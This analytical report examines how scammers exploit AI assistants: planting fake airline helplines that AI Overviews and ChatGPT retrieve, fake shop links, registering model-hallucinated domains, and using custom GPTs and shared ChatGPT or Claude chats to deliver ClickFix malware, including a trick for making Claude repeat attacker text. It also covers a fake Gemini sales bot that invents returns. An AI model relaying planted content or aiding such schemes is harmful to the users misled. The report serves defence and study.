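*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes one way scammers target travellers. They hack the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and, without the administrators noticing, publish PDF files containing false customer service numbers for airlines and hotels. Couch-Friedman, who takes up readers' complaints for the travel site The Points Guy, reports that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode have presented such numbers as the official lines of major travel companies.

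Suppose a scammer has put a file headed "Aldermere Air refunds" on a museum's website. The number in it could reach the traveller in four steps, each removing something that might have made them suspicious.

| Step | What happens | Warning sign that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The scammer puts the number on a real museum's site | A strange or misspelt domain name |
| Retrieval | The AI system picks the file from among many pages | Rival results with a different number |
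| Extraction | The system takes the passage with the number and leaves the rest | Clumsy writing elsewhere in the file, and the oddity of a museum publishing an airline's helpline |
| Writing | The model puts the number beside the airline's real opening hours | Any difference in tone between the true details and the false one |

In a list of search results, the traveller would see an airline's phone number next to a museum's domain name. Anyone who reads domain names would have a strong hint that something is wrong. A citation in the AI answer could give the same hint, but only if the traveller looks at it.

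Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes a case where much of the harm came from how the AI wrote its answer. An AI Overview drew on malicious PDFs and presented a scammer's number as a "key contact" among genuine advice. The scammers targeted people who wanted to report fraud, and their numbers appeared in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support. Someone who has just lost money is in a hurry and may readily give login details to a supposed support agent. Graphika suggests that readers of such a summary may not notice that they have left the company's own pages. This is plausible, but Graphika based it on examining the answer, not on observing callers.

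False support numbers are much older than chatbots. Gizmodo points out that scammers planted them in Google Search for years. *Tech support scammers inject malicious phone numbers into big-name websites* (Goodin, 2025) describes scammers who bought Google ads at the top of the results and made their own number appear on the pages of well-known companies. Jérôme Segura, an analyst at the security company Malwarebytes, said people who clicked would believe that Apple was recommending the number. Domain names would have been little help to them, so lists of search results have not always given readers a fair chance to spot a scam either.

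Unlike the ads those scammers bought, which Google labelled as ads, a planted file needs no advertising budget and carries no label. In December 2025, the chief executive of Aurascape, which sells AI security, said that scammers bought search ads a decade ago and now target the systems that write answers. But Goodin reported on the ads in June 2025, so scammers seem to have added the new method without giving up the old one.

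### The Dark Sourcery campaign

In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz reported large-scale planting of false details, which they called Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the researchers' detection system had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands. The targets included airlines such as Delta and Lufthansa, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo.

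Attackers published posts, PDFs, reviews and fake support pages in bulk. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews then in some cases gave a fraudulent phone number or link as a company's own. The researchers stressed that the attackers had contaminated the sources the models draw on and had not hacked the models themselves.

The figure of 374 is a count of brands under attack. It could include brands whose false numbers seldom got into an answer, and it can't be used to calculate a rate per question or the total amount lost. Globes also says that 92% of users accept AI answers as fact without verifying them, but it names no study. In *The Decision to Verify*, more than two-thirds of participants opened at least one ordinary website, though they had more encouragement to check than people do at home.

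People who ring one of the numbers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to do what they want, such as changing a flight. The agent then charges far more than the airline would, or asks for card details. Overcharging has an advantage over outright theft, because a caller who gets the new ticket may never learn that they rang the wrong company, and so never complain.

Couch-Friedman describes a traveller, Marcia Hannon, who came close to a much larger loss. Hannon was arranging a trip from Boston to Geneva for six people in their 70s and 80s when Swiss International Air Lines changed one of their flights, leaving too little time for the connection. The phone number on the tickets did not work, and the airline's chat window still showed 47 people ahead of her after more than an hour. Hannon searched Google, rang the number it displayed and got through immediately.

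The man who answered promised to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He emailed an authorisation form with the Swiss logo, and Hannon signed it. Moments later American Express sent a notice of a $4,500 charge from WHOP, a digital marketplace with no connection to the airline. Although Hannon had approved the charge, American Express had already flagged it as suspicious and did not approve it.

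The number may have come from an AI answer or from an ordinary search result, and the call centre may have had nothing to do with Dark Sourcery. The case still shows how the airline's own failures helped the scammer. Hannon had tried both official channels first, and advice to use the company's website would not have helped much because the queue was on the website.

### What the companies replied

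The researchers reported Dark Sourcery to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading information from AI was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible", since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the targeted companies the researchers contacted said that because nobody had breached their systems, they could not fix the problem and were not responsible for it.

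Google's answer is a defensible reading of its own rules, since reward programmes mostly cover flaws in software and no software had failed in the usual sense. But it leaves open which part of Google should deal with the false numbers.

OpenAI's answer is harder to defend. Suppose an assistant gives a false number with probability p each time someone asks. Then:

P(no false number in k attempts) = (1 − p)ᵏ

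If each answer has a 5% chance of containing the false number, an engineer who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. But if 10,000 customers ask the same question, about 500 of them will see it. A failed attempt to reproduce the error is evidence that it isn't constant, but even an occasional error can reach many people when a company has hundreds of millions of users.

According to Globes, thousands of new malicious posts appear every day on government and university websites and on social media. AI systems can keep getting the false details from archived copies after a site has deleted the original, and Globes concludes that removing individual posts is futile. That seems too pessimistic, because the posts are useless to a scammer once the phone number is disconnected, and a search company that identifies a fraudulent number can filter it out wherever it appears. Scammers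 can get new numbers, but they have to plant the content again each time.

### Why an obscure question needs so little planted content

Landymore recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that the journalist was a renowned hot dog eating champion. The journalist had made up the title to show how easily this could happen. There were presumably no genuine pages about it, so ChatGPT had nothing to compare with the false claim.

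A simple ratio shows why this matters. If m planted pages and g genuine pages answer a question, then:

planted share = m / (m + g)

When there are no genuine pages, a single planted page makes up all the evidence. If Aldermere publishes its refund number on one page, nine planted pages make up 90% of the evidence. For a big airline whose number appears on 500 genuine pages, a scammer would need 4,500 planted pages to reach the same share. Search systems don't simply count pages, and a good one should give the airline's own site much more weight than a forum post. But the ratio of planted to genuine pages helps explain why a joke about hot dogs took much less effort than a campaign against Delta.

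Agreement between sources can mislead when the same person wrote them. Lasker told Globes that people find a phone number entirely trustworthy when an AI presents it as fact and several sources support it. If three independent pages each have a one-in-ten chance of printing the same wrong number, all three will print it about once in 1,000 cases, but if one scammer wrote all three, the chance is still one in ten. A reader looking at the pages might spot the same odd phrases in each, but an AI answer that cites all three for one sentence gives no sign that one person wrote them.

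SafeSearch, a set of 300 tests presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines how AI systems handle unreliable pages in their search results. The researchers tested 17 models, and the worst combination of model and search method gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of cases.

Like the rates that Luo and colleagues found, this figure applies only when a search has returned a bad page, so the rate in everyday searches would be much lower. But a search on the hot dog question was almost certain to return the bad page, so the reader was protected only if the system didn't accept the page's false claims.

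### Copies of closed and living shops

Scammers plant links to fake shops as well as false phone numbers. In June 2026, the British scam-checking service Ask Silver found such links in ChatGPT's answer to a request for popular purses and bags from the footwear retailer Russell & Bromley, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). The answer listed products, prices and sources, but some of the sources were copies of the retailer's site with discounts of up to 80%.

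Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January, and the clothing company Next had bought it. Anna Jones of Ask Silver says in TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) that no official Russell & Bromley website remained, although customers were probably still searching for one. A closed shop leaves a gap like the one around the hot dog title, except that the people searching want to spend money. But ChatGPT also linked to copies of the website of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain that is still trading, so scammers don't depend on such gaps.

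*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, from the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards, adds that the copies took payment for goods that never arrived and got hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. It doesn't say how many of those visitors paid.

National Trading Standards attributes the problem to criminals who slip malicious documents into models' training data. Jones had called such "poisoning" only a possibility. The evidence fits retrieval from the web better, because ChatGPT's answer came with links to sources, and OpenAI said it had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, which would not erase anything a model had learned in training. The research that National Trading Standards cites also concerns hidden weaknesses that certain words trigger, whereas Ask Silver asked an ordinary shopping question. The difference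 matters because a company can clean an index much faster than it can retrain a model.

A shopper sent to a fake shop has another chance to notice the scam, unlike someone given a fake phone number. TechSpot lists signs that remain visible on such sites, including altered domain names, steep discounts and requests for bank transfers. But a shopper who already believes the shop is genuine because of an AI answer may not look for these signs.

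*I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, published by Tom's Guide, describes what seems to be one such case. The writer ordered a swimsuit and shorts from what looked like a popular brand's official site, but the goods never came and the real company had no record of the order. The fake site was well written, and its 50% discount was attractive but not suspicious. The writer noticed that the site had no contact page only when trying to trace the order. As the publication's AI editor, the writer presumably knew better than most shoppers that chatbots make mistakes.

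OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it knew of a small number of potentially deceptive sites in ChatGPT's shopping results and had acted on those it had identified. The article's writer calls the fraud "largely a web problem rather than an AI problem", which fits the shared-web view. Fake shops reached people through search results and ads long before ChatGPT. But in Podqi's tests, most of the AI answers that included a risky shop recommended it in words, which a list of search results doesn't do.

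### Web addresses that a model makes up

Sometimes a model produces a false web address on its own, and a scammer only has to register it. The security company Netcraft tested this in 2025 by asking models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

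Netcraft found that 34% of the different domains in the answers didn't belong to the brand, counting each domain once however many answers gave it. It concludes that more than one in three users could land on a site that the brand doesn't own, but the share of users at risk could be far lower. Suppose ten people ask where to log in to their bank, and nine get the right address and one gets an invented one. Half of the domains are wrong, but only one person in ten has been misled. An unregistered address also does no harm until somebody buys it.

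The danger was greater for credit unions and regional banks than for global companies, probably because the models had seen less text about them. Here too, details are easiest to get wrong when few genuine pages mention them.

*Phantom Squatting*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a much larger test from June 2026. The team put 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two small models released in 2025. The models produced 2.1 million web addresses, of which about 13,200 (0.6%) were confirmed as malicious. About 250,000 invented domains were still unregistered. The questions deliberately exploited known weaknesses of language models, so ordinary users should encounter malicious addresses less often.

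In one case, Unit 42 flagged a domain as one that models were likely to invent, and 23 days later an attacker used it for a phishing kit, a ready-made set of pages for stealing login details. This shows that a model can produce the address of a fraudulent site before the site exists. It is less certain that the attacker got the address from a model, because someone trying to think of a convincing false address for a brand might choose the same one without help.

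The older version of this fraud is to register common misspellings of a brand's web address and wait for people to mistype it. Those people may notice the error in the address bar. An AI model can give many people the same invented address, which may look plausible and which a scammer can then register. Ranked search results have no equivalent, because a crawler can't index a page that doesn't exist. This method therefore depends more on AI-written answers than the others described here.

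Netcraft's best-known example, however, involved a page that did exist. Someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, and the first link led to an imitation hosted on Google's free website service, with the bank's real site further down. This was a retrieval failure, and a badly filtered list of search results could also have put the fake page first. Netcraft argues that AI answers make the problem worse by removing cues such as verified domains and extracts. The company has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells services that detect and remove fake sites, but AI answers do remove those cues.

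### Code that calls a fraudulent service

Programmers face a similar problem when an assistant writes code that connects to an outside service, as happened to the developer who lost about $2,500 after running code from ChatGPT. Netcraft describes another such fraud, in which a fake service imitated a genuine connection to Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Programs that used it sent their transactions to the attacker's wallet.

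The attacker promoted the service with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The accounts that posted these had detailed profiles and a believable history of activity. At least five people copied the code into their own public projects.

Only some of those projects showed signs of being built with help from AI coding tools, so some victims may have found the code through an ordinary search. Netcraft presents the case as an attempt to poison coding assistants, but the same tutorials would also attract human readers. Netcraft acknowledges that most assistants already look for malicious patterns and consider the credibility of the account that published the code.

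Programmers copied code from forums for decades before assistants existed, and some of that code was malicious. But a forum page has a date, an author and replies, which may include a warning. An assistant delivers the code without them and adapts it to the programmer's own project, where a single false address can sit among hundreds of harmless lines. The five public copies could also mislead others. They are independent projects by real people, but a system that counts them as separate support for the false service will make the same mistake as if it counted three pages by one scammer separately.

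### When an agent does the buying

In all these cases, a person took the last step. Hannon signed a form, the swimsuit buyer placed an order, and the developer ran the code. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots can buy things through accounts the user has connected, so a payment may go through without anyone looking at the shop first.

Unit 42 warns that agents may go straight to a web address that a model has produced, without anyone checking it. When an agent does the buying, its user never reads the confident sentence about the official shop, so the fraud depends on whether the user trusted the agent enough to connect a card rather than on whether they trust what they read.

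An agent could also be more careful than its user. Before every order, it could compare domain names and look for a contact page, which the swimsuit buyer looked for only after ordering. The models in the shopping test that Manic reported varied enough that either outcome is possible.

Shopping through an AI agent mainly changes how the losses are distributed. Suppose 1,000 people come across the same fake shop and one in ten pays. The other 900 lose nothing, and some of them may report the shop. If all 1,000 use the same agent and it tends to make the same choice each time, the number of victims could be close to zero or close to 1,000. Careful people who let the agent buy for them rely on its caution instead of their own.

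Customers still have some protection after an agent has paid. American Express stopped Hannon's charge even though Hannon had approved it, and a card company can do the same when software approves a charge. However, Couch-Friedman reports that banks and card companies are becoming less willing to refund customers after such frauds. They may be even less willing when the customer gave an agent permission to spend.

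## Malware and scams that use a trusted assistant's site or name

Attackers can publish their own text on an assistant's real website, so they don't need to get planted content through its retrieval system to mislead people. ChatGPT and Claude both let users make pages public on their companies' own domains. Other scammers use only an assistant's name, putting it on their own chatbot or email.

### The "Plus 5.6" chatbot

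In September 2026, the security company Huntress found a malicious custom GPT on the ChatGPT website. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and can publish. The attackers named this one "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official OpenAI model. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) and *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* (Keverenge, 2026) describe the stages of the attack.

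| Stage | What the person sees | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A sponsored link above Google's ordinary results for "chatgpt" | An advert that leads to the attackers' page |
| Custom GPT | A ChatGPT page with the real domain in the address bar | A chatbot that the attackers set up with ChatGPT's own tools |
| First message | A notice that ChatGPT is having problems, with a link to a backup site | Essentially the same reply, whatever the person types |
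| Security check | A page that looks like a Cloudflare test for telling people from bots | A page built with Google's free website service |
| Verification | A request to copy some text and paste it into Windows | A command that starts the infection |
| Infection | Nothing obvious | A genuine program signed by Canon, which loads the attackers' code |

The attack installs a remote access trojan on the computer, which lets the attackers watch the screen, search files, record through the webcam and microphone, and install more malware. Security researchers call the fake check "ClickFix", a trick in which attackers invent a problem and get the victim to run the supposed fix. Palmer (2026) explains in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that the trick often gets past a computer's protections because the victim runs the command.

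Only the second and third stages take place on the genuine ChatGPT domain. The address bar then shows a Google Sites page, which is an odd place for either ChatGPT or Cloudflare. But by then the person has reason to expect a different address, because they have just read on ChatGPT's own site that there would be one.

Huntress said it had responded to at least 40 incidents that came from the Google Sites domain and had confirmed that two of them began with a custom GPT. Palmer's article gives only the figure of 40, describing these as infections related to the campaign, which makes the custom GPT seem responsible for more infections than the evidence shows. The other victims may have come through it without leaving a trace, or they may have reached the fake check some other way. The case shows that the method can work, but not that it works better than an ordinary link to the same page.

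Adverts reported in October used the same route. Tom's Guide's *Security researchers discover fake ChatGPT ads that trick you into downloading malware* reports that researchers at the company Island saw sponsored Google links take Windows users to custom GPTs and then to a ClickFix trap. The adverts led to real ChatGPT pages rather than to an imitation of the site. Island and Huntress may have found the same campaign.

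Attackers had also used a false outage notice before. An Azerbaijani government alert, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), describes attackers who used a public ChatGPT link to display a web page they had designed. On the page, they claimed that heavy traffic had taken the web version offline and offered a desktop app instead.

### Shared chats that led Mac users to password-stealing software

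ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also let users publish a copy of a conversation, usually to show a friend or colleague. In December 2025, Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* described a Mac user who searched Google for a way to clear disk space. Two links near the top of the page led to shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and the other with Grok. Both gave neat, numbered instructions that included a command for Terminal, the Mac program that runs typed commands.

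The user opened the ChatGPT page and ran the command. The command fetched a script that prompted the user for the Mac's password, checked it in the background, and used it to take full control of the machine. The script then installed AMOS, a program that collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. If the Mac had either of two popular wallet apps, AMOS replaced it with a copy that prompted the user for the wallet's recovery phrase.

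Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes how attackers made a similar page that posed as a guide to installing OpenAI's Atlas browser. They used carefully written prompts to make ChatGPT write the guide, then cleaned up the earlier part of the conversation before sharing it. Readers therefore could not see that ChatGPT had written the guide at the attackers' request.

When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether it was wise to follow the instructions, ChatGPT answered that they were not safe. A Mac user who asked ChatGPT the same question would therefore have been better off than one who relied on a page on ChatGPT's website.

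Attackers then used the method with Claude. In February 2026, Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026) confirmed a campaign that used public Claude pages and hijacked Google Ads accounts to spread MacSync, another password stealer. It cites Moonlock Lab's count of more than 15,600 exposed users.

AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* describes malicious pages published as artifacts, which are content that Claude makes in a separate panel of a chat and that the user can publish. The pages gave false instructions for installing Homebrew, a tool that many programmers use to add software to a Mac. Two of them had received about 25,000 clicks, according to their own counters. These figures count people who saw the pages, and far fewer may have run the command in the instructions.

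By May, attackers were sharing Claude chats under the name "Apple Support". In *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026), Moonlock describes opening an account under that name with only an email address and asking Claude to repeat the attackers' instructions word for word. Claude did so and added a scam warning at the end, but the site still let Moonlock publish the chat. The attackers seem to have avoided the warning by telling Claude to memorise the text and repeat it when given a cue.

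In July, attackers used a Claude artifact that looked like the download page for Claude's desktop app. According to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, people reached the page through Bing, and the campaign hit more than 29 organisations. Victims downloaded malware that they thought was the app, with no Terminal command involved.

### What the search page and the assistant's page each contributed

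The attackers in December probably paid for at least some of their two links' prominence on Google, though Huntress blamed manipulated search rankings. When The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) repeated the search, the ChatGPT link was at the top of Google's sponsored results. Huntress also wrote that the two links appeared above the ordinary results, where Google usually puts adverts. Kaspersky found the fake Atlas guide through an advert too.

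If so, the advertising label on the search page was a warning, but Ofcom found that many people can't pick out paid results. An advert near the top also gets the advantage of a high position without having to be relevant or well regarded.

The list also showed a domain name beside the link, which made things worse in this case. A reader who checks domain names might reject an airline's helpline on a museum's website, but the same check would lead them to accept a ChatGPT link. A domain name identifies who runs a site but not who wrote a particular page, and on a site that publishes its users' work, the writer may be a stranger to the operator.

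Kaspersky notes that criminals had already used Dropbox, Google Docs and GitHub in this way. Most people who open a Google document know that another user wrote it, but a shared chat has the layout and tone of an answer from the assistant, so readers can easily mistake the assistant for the author.

The December attack had warning signs, although Huntress says it involved no red flags. Kaspersky notes that a line above the fake guide it examined read "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". The Eclectic Light Company adds that part of the command was encoded to hide its purpose, and that the password request was worded wrongly and displayed the password as the user typed it, which a genuine request in Terminal never does. Anyone could read the line above the guide, but only people who know Terminal well would recognize the other signs, and they are not the people most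 likely to look up how to free disk space.

### Whether the real domain brought in more people

Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one set of attackers as they moved from imitation websites to Claude's own site. From April to June 2026, they bought Google adverts aimed mainly at people looking for AI programming tools. Trend Micro counted visits in six waves, and the table shows the totals by where the adverts led.

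| Dates in 2026 | Where the adverts led | Visits | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April to 5 May | Imitation download pages on GitLab's free hosting | 1,899 | 68 |
| 6 to 14 May | Almost entirely shared Claude chats | 294 | 33 |
| 21 May to 14 June | Shared Claude chats | 337 | 13 |

Trend Micro calls these visitors "victims" and puts their number at over 2,000, but they were not necessarily infected. It also calls the move to Claude's site a significant escalation, although daily visits fell by about 80% after it.

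The attackers would have infected as many people in June as in April only if the share of visitors who ran the command had risen about fivefold. That share may have risen, because a page on Claude's real site is more convincing than a misspelt imitation, but Trend Micro has no figures for it. Visits may also have fallen because the attackers spent less on adverts or because Google caught more of them. Trend Micro probably sees only part of the traffic, since AdGuard found ten times as many clicks on just two pages.

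The attackers may have moved to Claude's domain mainly to avoid automated checks. Browser warnings and security filters rely heavily on a site's reputation, and Trend Micro says a page there gets past them more easily. The attackers also had to keep replacing their imitation pages, which used 92 different addresses on GitLab alone. If that was the reason, the real domain helps the page keep reaching people, whether or not it makes them more trusting.

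### Scams that borrow only the name

In February 2026, the security company Malwarebytes found a website selling "Google Coin", a cryptocurrency that doesn't exist. *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”* (Dasic, 2026) describes the site's sales chatbot, which introduced itself as Gemini and used Gemini's sparkle icon. The site had no connection to Google, which anyone could have discovered by checking the domain.

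The chatbot helped the scam by answering questions. When Malwarebytes asked about buying 100 coins, it replied that $395 invested now would be worth $2,755 once the coin was listed. The multiplication was correct, but the future price was invented. The chatbot would not name a registered company, regulator or auditor, and never acknowledged that the project could be a scam. It passed harder questions to an unnamed "manager", who Dasic suspects was a human salesperson. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency, which they could not get back.

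Investment fraud has always needed somebody to persuade doubters, and each salesperson can handle only so many. Dasic argues that a chatbot removes this limit because it can talk to hundreds of visitors at once. Dasic doesn't say how many victims there were, so it is unclear whether the chatbot closed more sales than a well-written web page would have.

Scammers also use a simpler form of impersonation, by email. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails that appeared to come from ChatGPT and asked people to update their subscription payment details. The links led to pages that collected names, addresses and card numbers. Microsoft counted 4,500 of these emails on 5 May, nearly all sent to South Africa, and up to 100,000 in a day from the wider campaign. ChatGPT's name is useful to the scammers simply because so many people have an account. The scam doesn't depend on trust in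 an AI's judgement, and the same email would work with the name of a bank or a streaming service.

### Which kind of trust each case used

Huntress lists five kinds of trust behind the December attack: trust in the search engine, the platform, the familiar look of a chat, the content of the advice, and the habit of copying commands. For comparison with the other cases, a more useful division is trust in a domain, a brand, technical advice and a conversation.

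| Case | Genuine domain | Brand | Step-by-step technical advice | Conversation that answers objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plus 5.6" | Yes, until the link to the backup site | ChatGPT, then Cloudflare | Slight: one instruction, posing as a security check | No, the reply was always the same |
| Shared chats for Mac users | Yes | ChatGPT, Grok or Claude, sometimes with Apple | Yes | No, only a copy of a finished chat |
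| Claude artifact posing as a download page | Yes | Claude | No | No |
| "Google Coin" | No | Gemini and Google | No | Yes |
| Subscription emails | No | ChatGPT | No | No |

Every case used a brand, and the shared chats most resemble the over-reliance seen in the car experiment. The Mac users had a practical problem, received a confident answer and followed it, which is the kind of mistake that automation bias produces. They also had little chance of judging the advice. Huntress correctly tells people that no legitimate website asks them to paste a command to prove they are human, but this would not have helped with the false Homebrew guide, because Homebrew's official instructions also involve pasting a command.

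"Plus 5.6" depended much less on anyone believing an AI. Its victims wanted to use ChatGPT and followed what looked like a routine notice from the company that runs it. A fake outage page on a bank's real website would probably have worked as well.

The Google Coin chatbot most challenges the idea that readers are safer when they can ask questions. A sceptical visitor might sensibly ask about the returns or the company behind the coin, but every answer came from the seller. Questions help only when the source has some reason to answer honestly, or when the reader takes a refusal as a bad sign. The best evidence against the chatbot was its refusal to name a company, which visitors saw only if they asked.

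### How the companies responded

OpenAI had removed "Plus 5.6" by 25 September, after Huntress reported it. Two days later, the researchers found another custom GPT from the same campaign. It was still online when Zorz checked at the end of the month, but no longer led to the fake security check. Google stopped showing the sponsored links to the December chats while The Eclectic Light Company was preparing its article.

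Anthropic labels public artifacts "user-generated and unverified" but, according to Huntress, does not otherwise vet them. Anthropic had taken down the fake download page by 22 July, but Huntress continued to see infections from the same download site through August, because the malware was never on Claude's site and the attackers could send people to it by other routes.

After Trend Micro's report, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the malicious chats and began work on further measures against abuse of the sharing feature. Removing chats one at a time achieves little against attackers like these. In the last wave they used at least 61 chats in 25 days, about one every ten hours, and each chat averaged between five and six recorded visits. Banning accounts hinders them more, but not much more if a new account still requires only an email address.

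## Which warnings and safeguards reduce misplaced trust

A warning that makes people doubt every answer equally stops some of them acting on wrong answers and others acting on right ones. A safeguard therefore has to be judged by its effect on both over-reliance and under-reliance. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, and both changes are in percentage points, then:

extra right decisions per 100 answers = e × fall in over-reliance − (1 − e) × rise in under-reliance

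Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and the warning "AI can make mistakes" cuts over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) from 60% to 40% but raises under-reliance (rejecting right answers) by 5 percentage points. Per 100 answers, people make 0.1 × 20 = 2 more right decisions on the wrong answers and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 fewer on the right ones, a net loss of 2.5. The warning would still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer did more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

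### Colouring doubtful figures

After the car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second one to test whether people would notice the Toyota error if the tool marked it. This time all 120 participants used an AI tool. The tool ran on GPT-3, an older model that output a probability for each piece of text it generated. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in green if the model had given them a probability above 50%, and in red otherwise. A third saw only the red marking.

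On the hard task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both red and green, and 53% of those who saw only red. Both gains were statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show whether adding green helped.

The colours worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. In the plain-text group, 19 people began both the second task, which was easy, and the third, which was hard, by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly. All 19 chose correctly on the easy task and wrongly on the hard one, and only two asked a useful follow-up question on either. Among people who saw the colours and began the same way, 5 out of 24 followed up on the easy task and 15 out of 31 on the hard one. They checked wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, unlike participants in *The Decision to Verify*.

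However, the conditions were very favourable, because the researchers had supplied the model with the true measurements for everything except the first query of the hard task. Red therefore appeared mainly where there was an error, and anyone who asked again could get the right figure. Accuracy on the easy tasks was about the same in all three groups, so there was no sign of under-reliance, but few right answers were red. The experiment shows that people respond to a good signal, but not what they do when the signal is wrong or when a second search repeats the mistake.

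### Saying "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of doubt in a randomized experiment. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up the answers anywhere. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", whose text was taken almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The system's answers were right on four questions and wrong on four.

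One group saw AI answers, half of which began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A second group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A third saw the same answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers. People who saw unhedged answers were right 63.9% of the time. The first-person group did significantly better, at 72.8%, but the impersonal group's 67.9% was not a significant improvement. People who saw no AI answers scored 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

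Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the system was wrong had agreed with it. The accuracy figures from Kim and colleagues can therefore be converted directly into the rates at which people accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones.

| Answers people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
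| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Some of this agreement was coincidence. People who never saw the system's answers still gave the same wrong answer 35.3% of the time.

Within their groups, the impersonal hedge lowered over-reliance more than the first-person hedge did (15.2 points against 8.4), but it also raised under-reliance more (11.7 points against 3.0). The first-person group did better overall partly because it was also more sceptical of wrong answers that had no hedge. This breakdown was exploratory, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

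Half of the hedged answers were wrong, a far higher share than in ordinary use. On these figures, a first-person hedge leads to more right decisions only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong (3.0 / 11.4). The threshold for the impersonal hedge is about 43%. If a system that is wrong 10% of the time hedged at random, people would make about two fewer right decisions per 100 hedged answers with the first-person hedge, and about nine fewer with the impersonal one.

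A system can pass those thresholds only by hedging wrong answers more often than right ones. Let h be the share of wrong answers that get a hedge, and f the share of right answers that do:

P(wrong | hedged) = (e × h) / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If it hedges 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, 40% of its hedged answers are wrong, which is enough for a first-person hedge to help. If it hedges 60 of the wrong answers and 540 of the right ones, only 10% of its hedged answers are wrong. This matches the error rate across all its answers, so the hedges don't help readers identify the wrong ones.

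A model's confidence may not be the best guide to which parts of an answer to doubt. Spatharioti and colleagues cite research on programming assistants in which highlighting code by how likely people were to edit it worked better than highlighting it by the model's confidence.

Hedges also make a product less attractive to users. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges improved accuracy the most, but people's stated desire to use the system averaged 2.91 out of five with those hedges and 3.25 without any.

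### Lower trust without better judgement

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlights on 817 people. Green meant that Google Search had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found either content that probably differed or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.157 points on the seven-point scale, and trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange highlights than for answers with both colours.

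Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the stated confidence is high or low. But nobody saw green alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of high confidence. The size of the two gaps also raises doubts about the conclusion. If about half of the ratings came from each version, orange alone lowered trust by roughly 0.33 points and the two colours together left it almost unchanged. Li and Aral, however, say that trust fell in both cases. Green may have largely offset the effect of orange, which would be a sensible way for readers to respond to the colours.

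Participants in the highlighting study rated answers but made no decisions based on them, so the lower ratings could reflect better judgement or indiscriminate suspicion. They also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than people did on plain ones. In the medical experiment, people took longer over hedged answers, though the difference was significant only for the impersonal wording. This is likely in part because the medical answers had links that readers could follow to resolve their doubts, while the highlighted answers had none.

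### Why these signals miss planted content

In the car experiment with colours, low probability was a useful warning because it reflected the model's uncertainty about a measurement. The same warning can fail for fraud. If an assistant has just fetched a page that lists a scammer's number as Aldermere's refund line, the model only has to copy the number and can assign a very high probability to every digit. That probability is justified in the narrow sense that the number is on the page.

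A signal based on agreement between sources can fail for the same reason. Campaigns such as Dark Sourcery plant a number on many sites, so a search for similar content would find many matches and the system would colour the number green. In the formula above, h would be close to zero for planted errors, even if the system hedged its own mistakes well.

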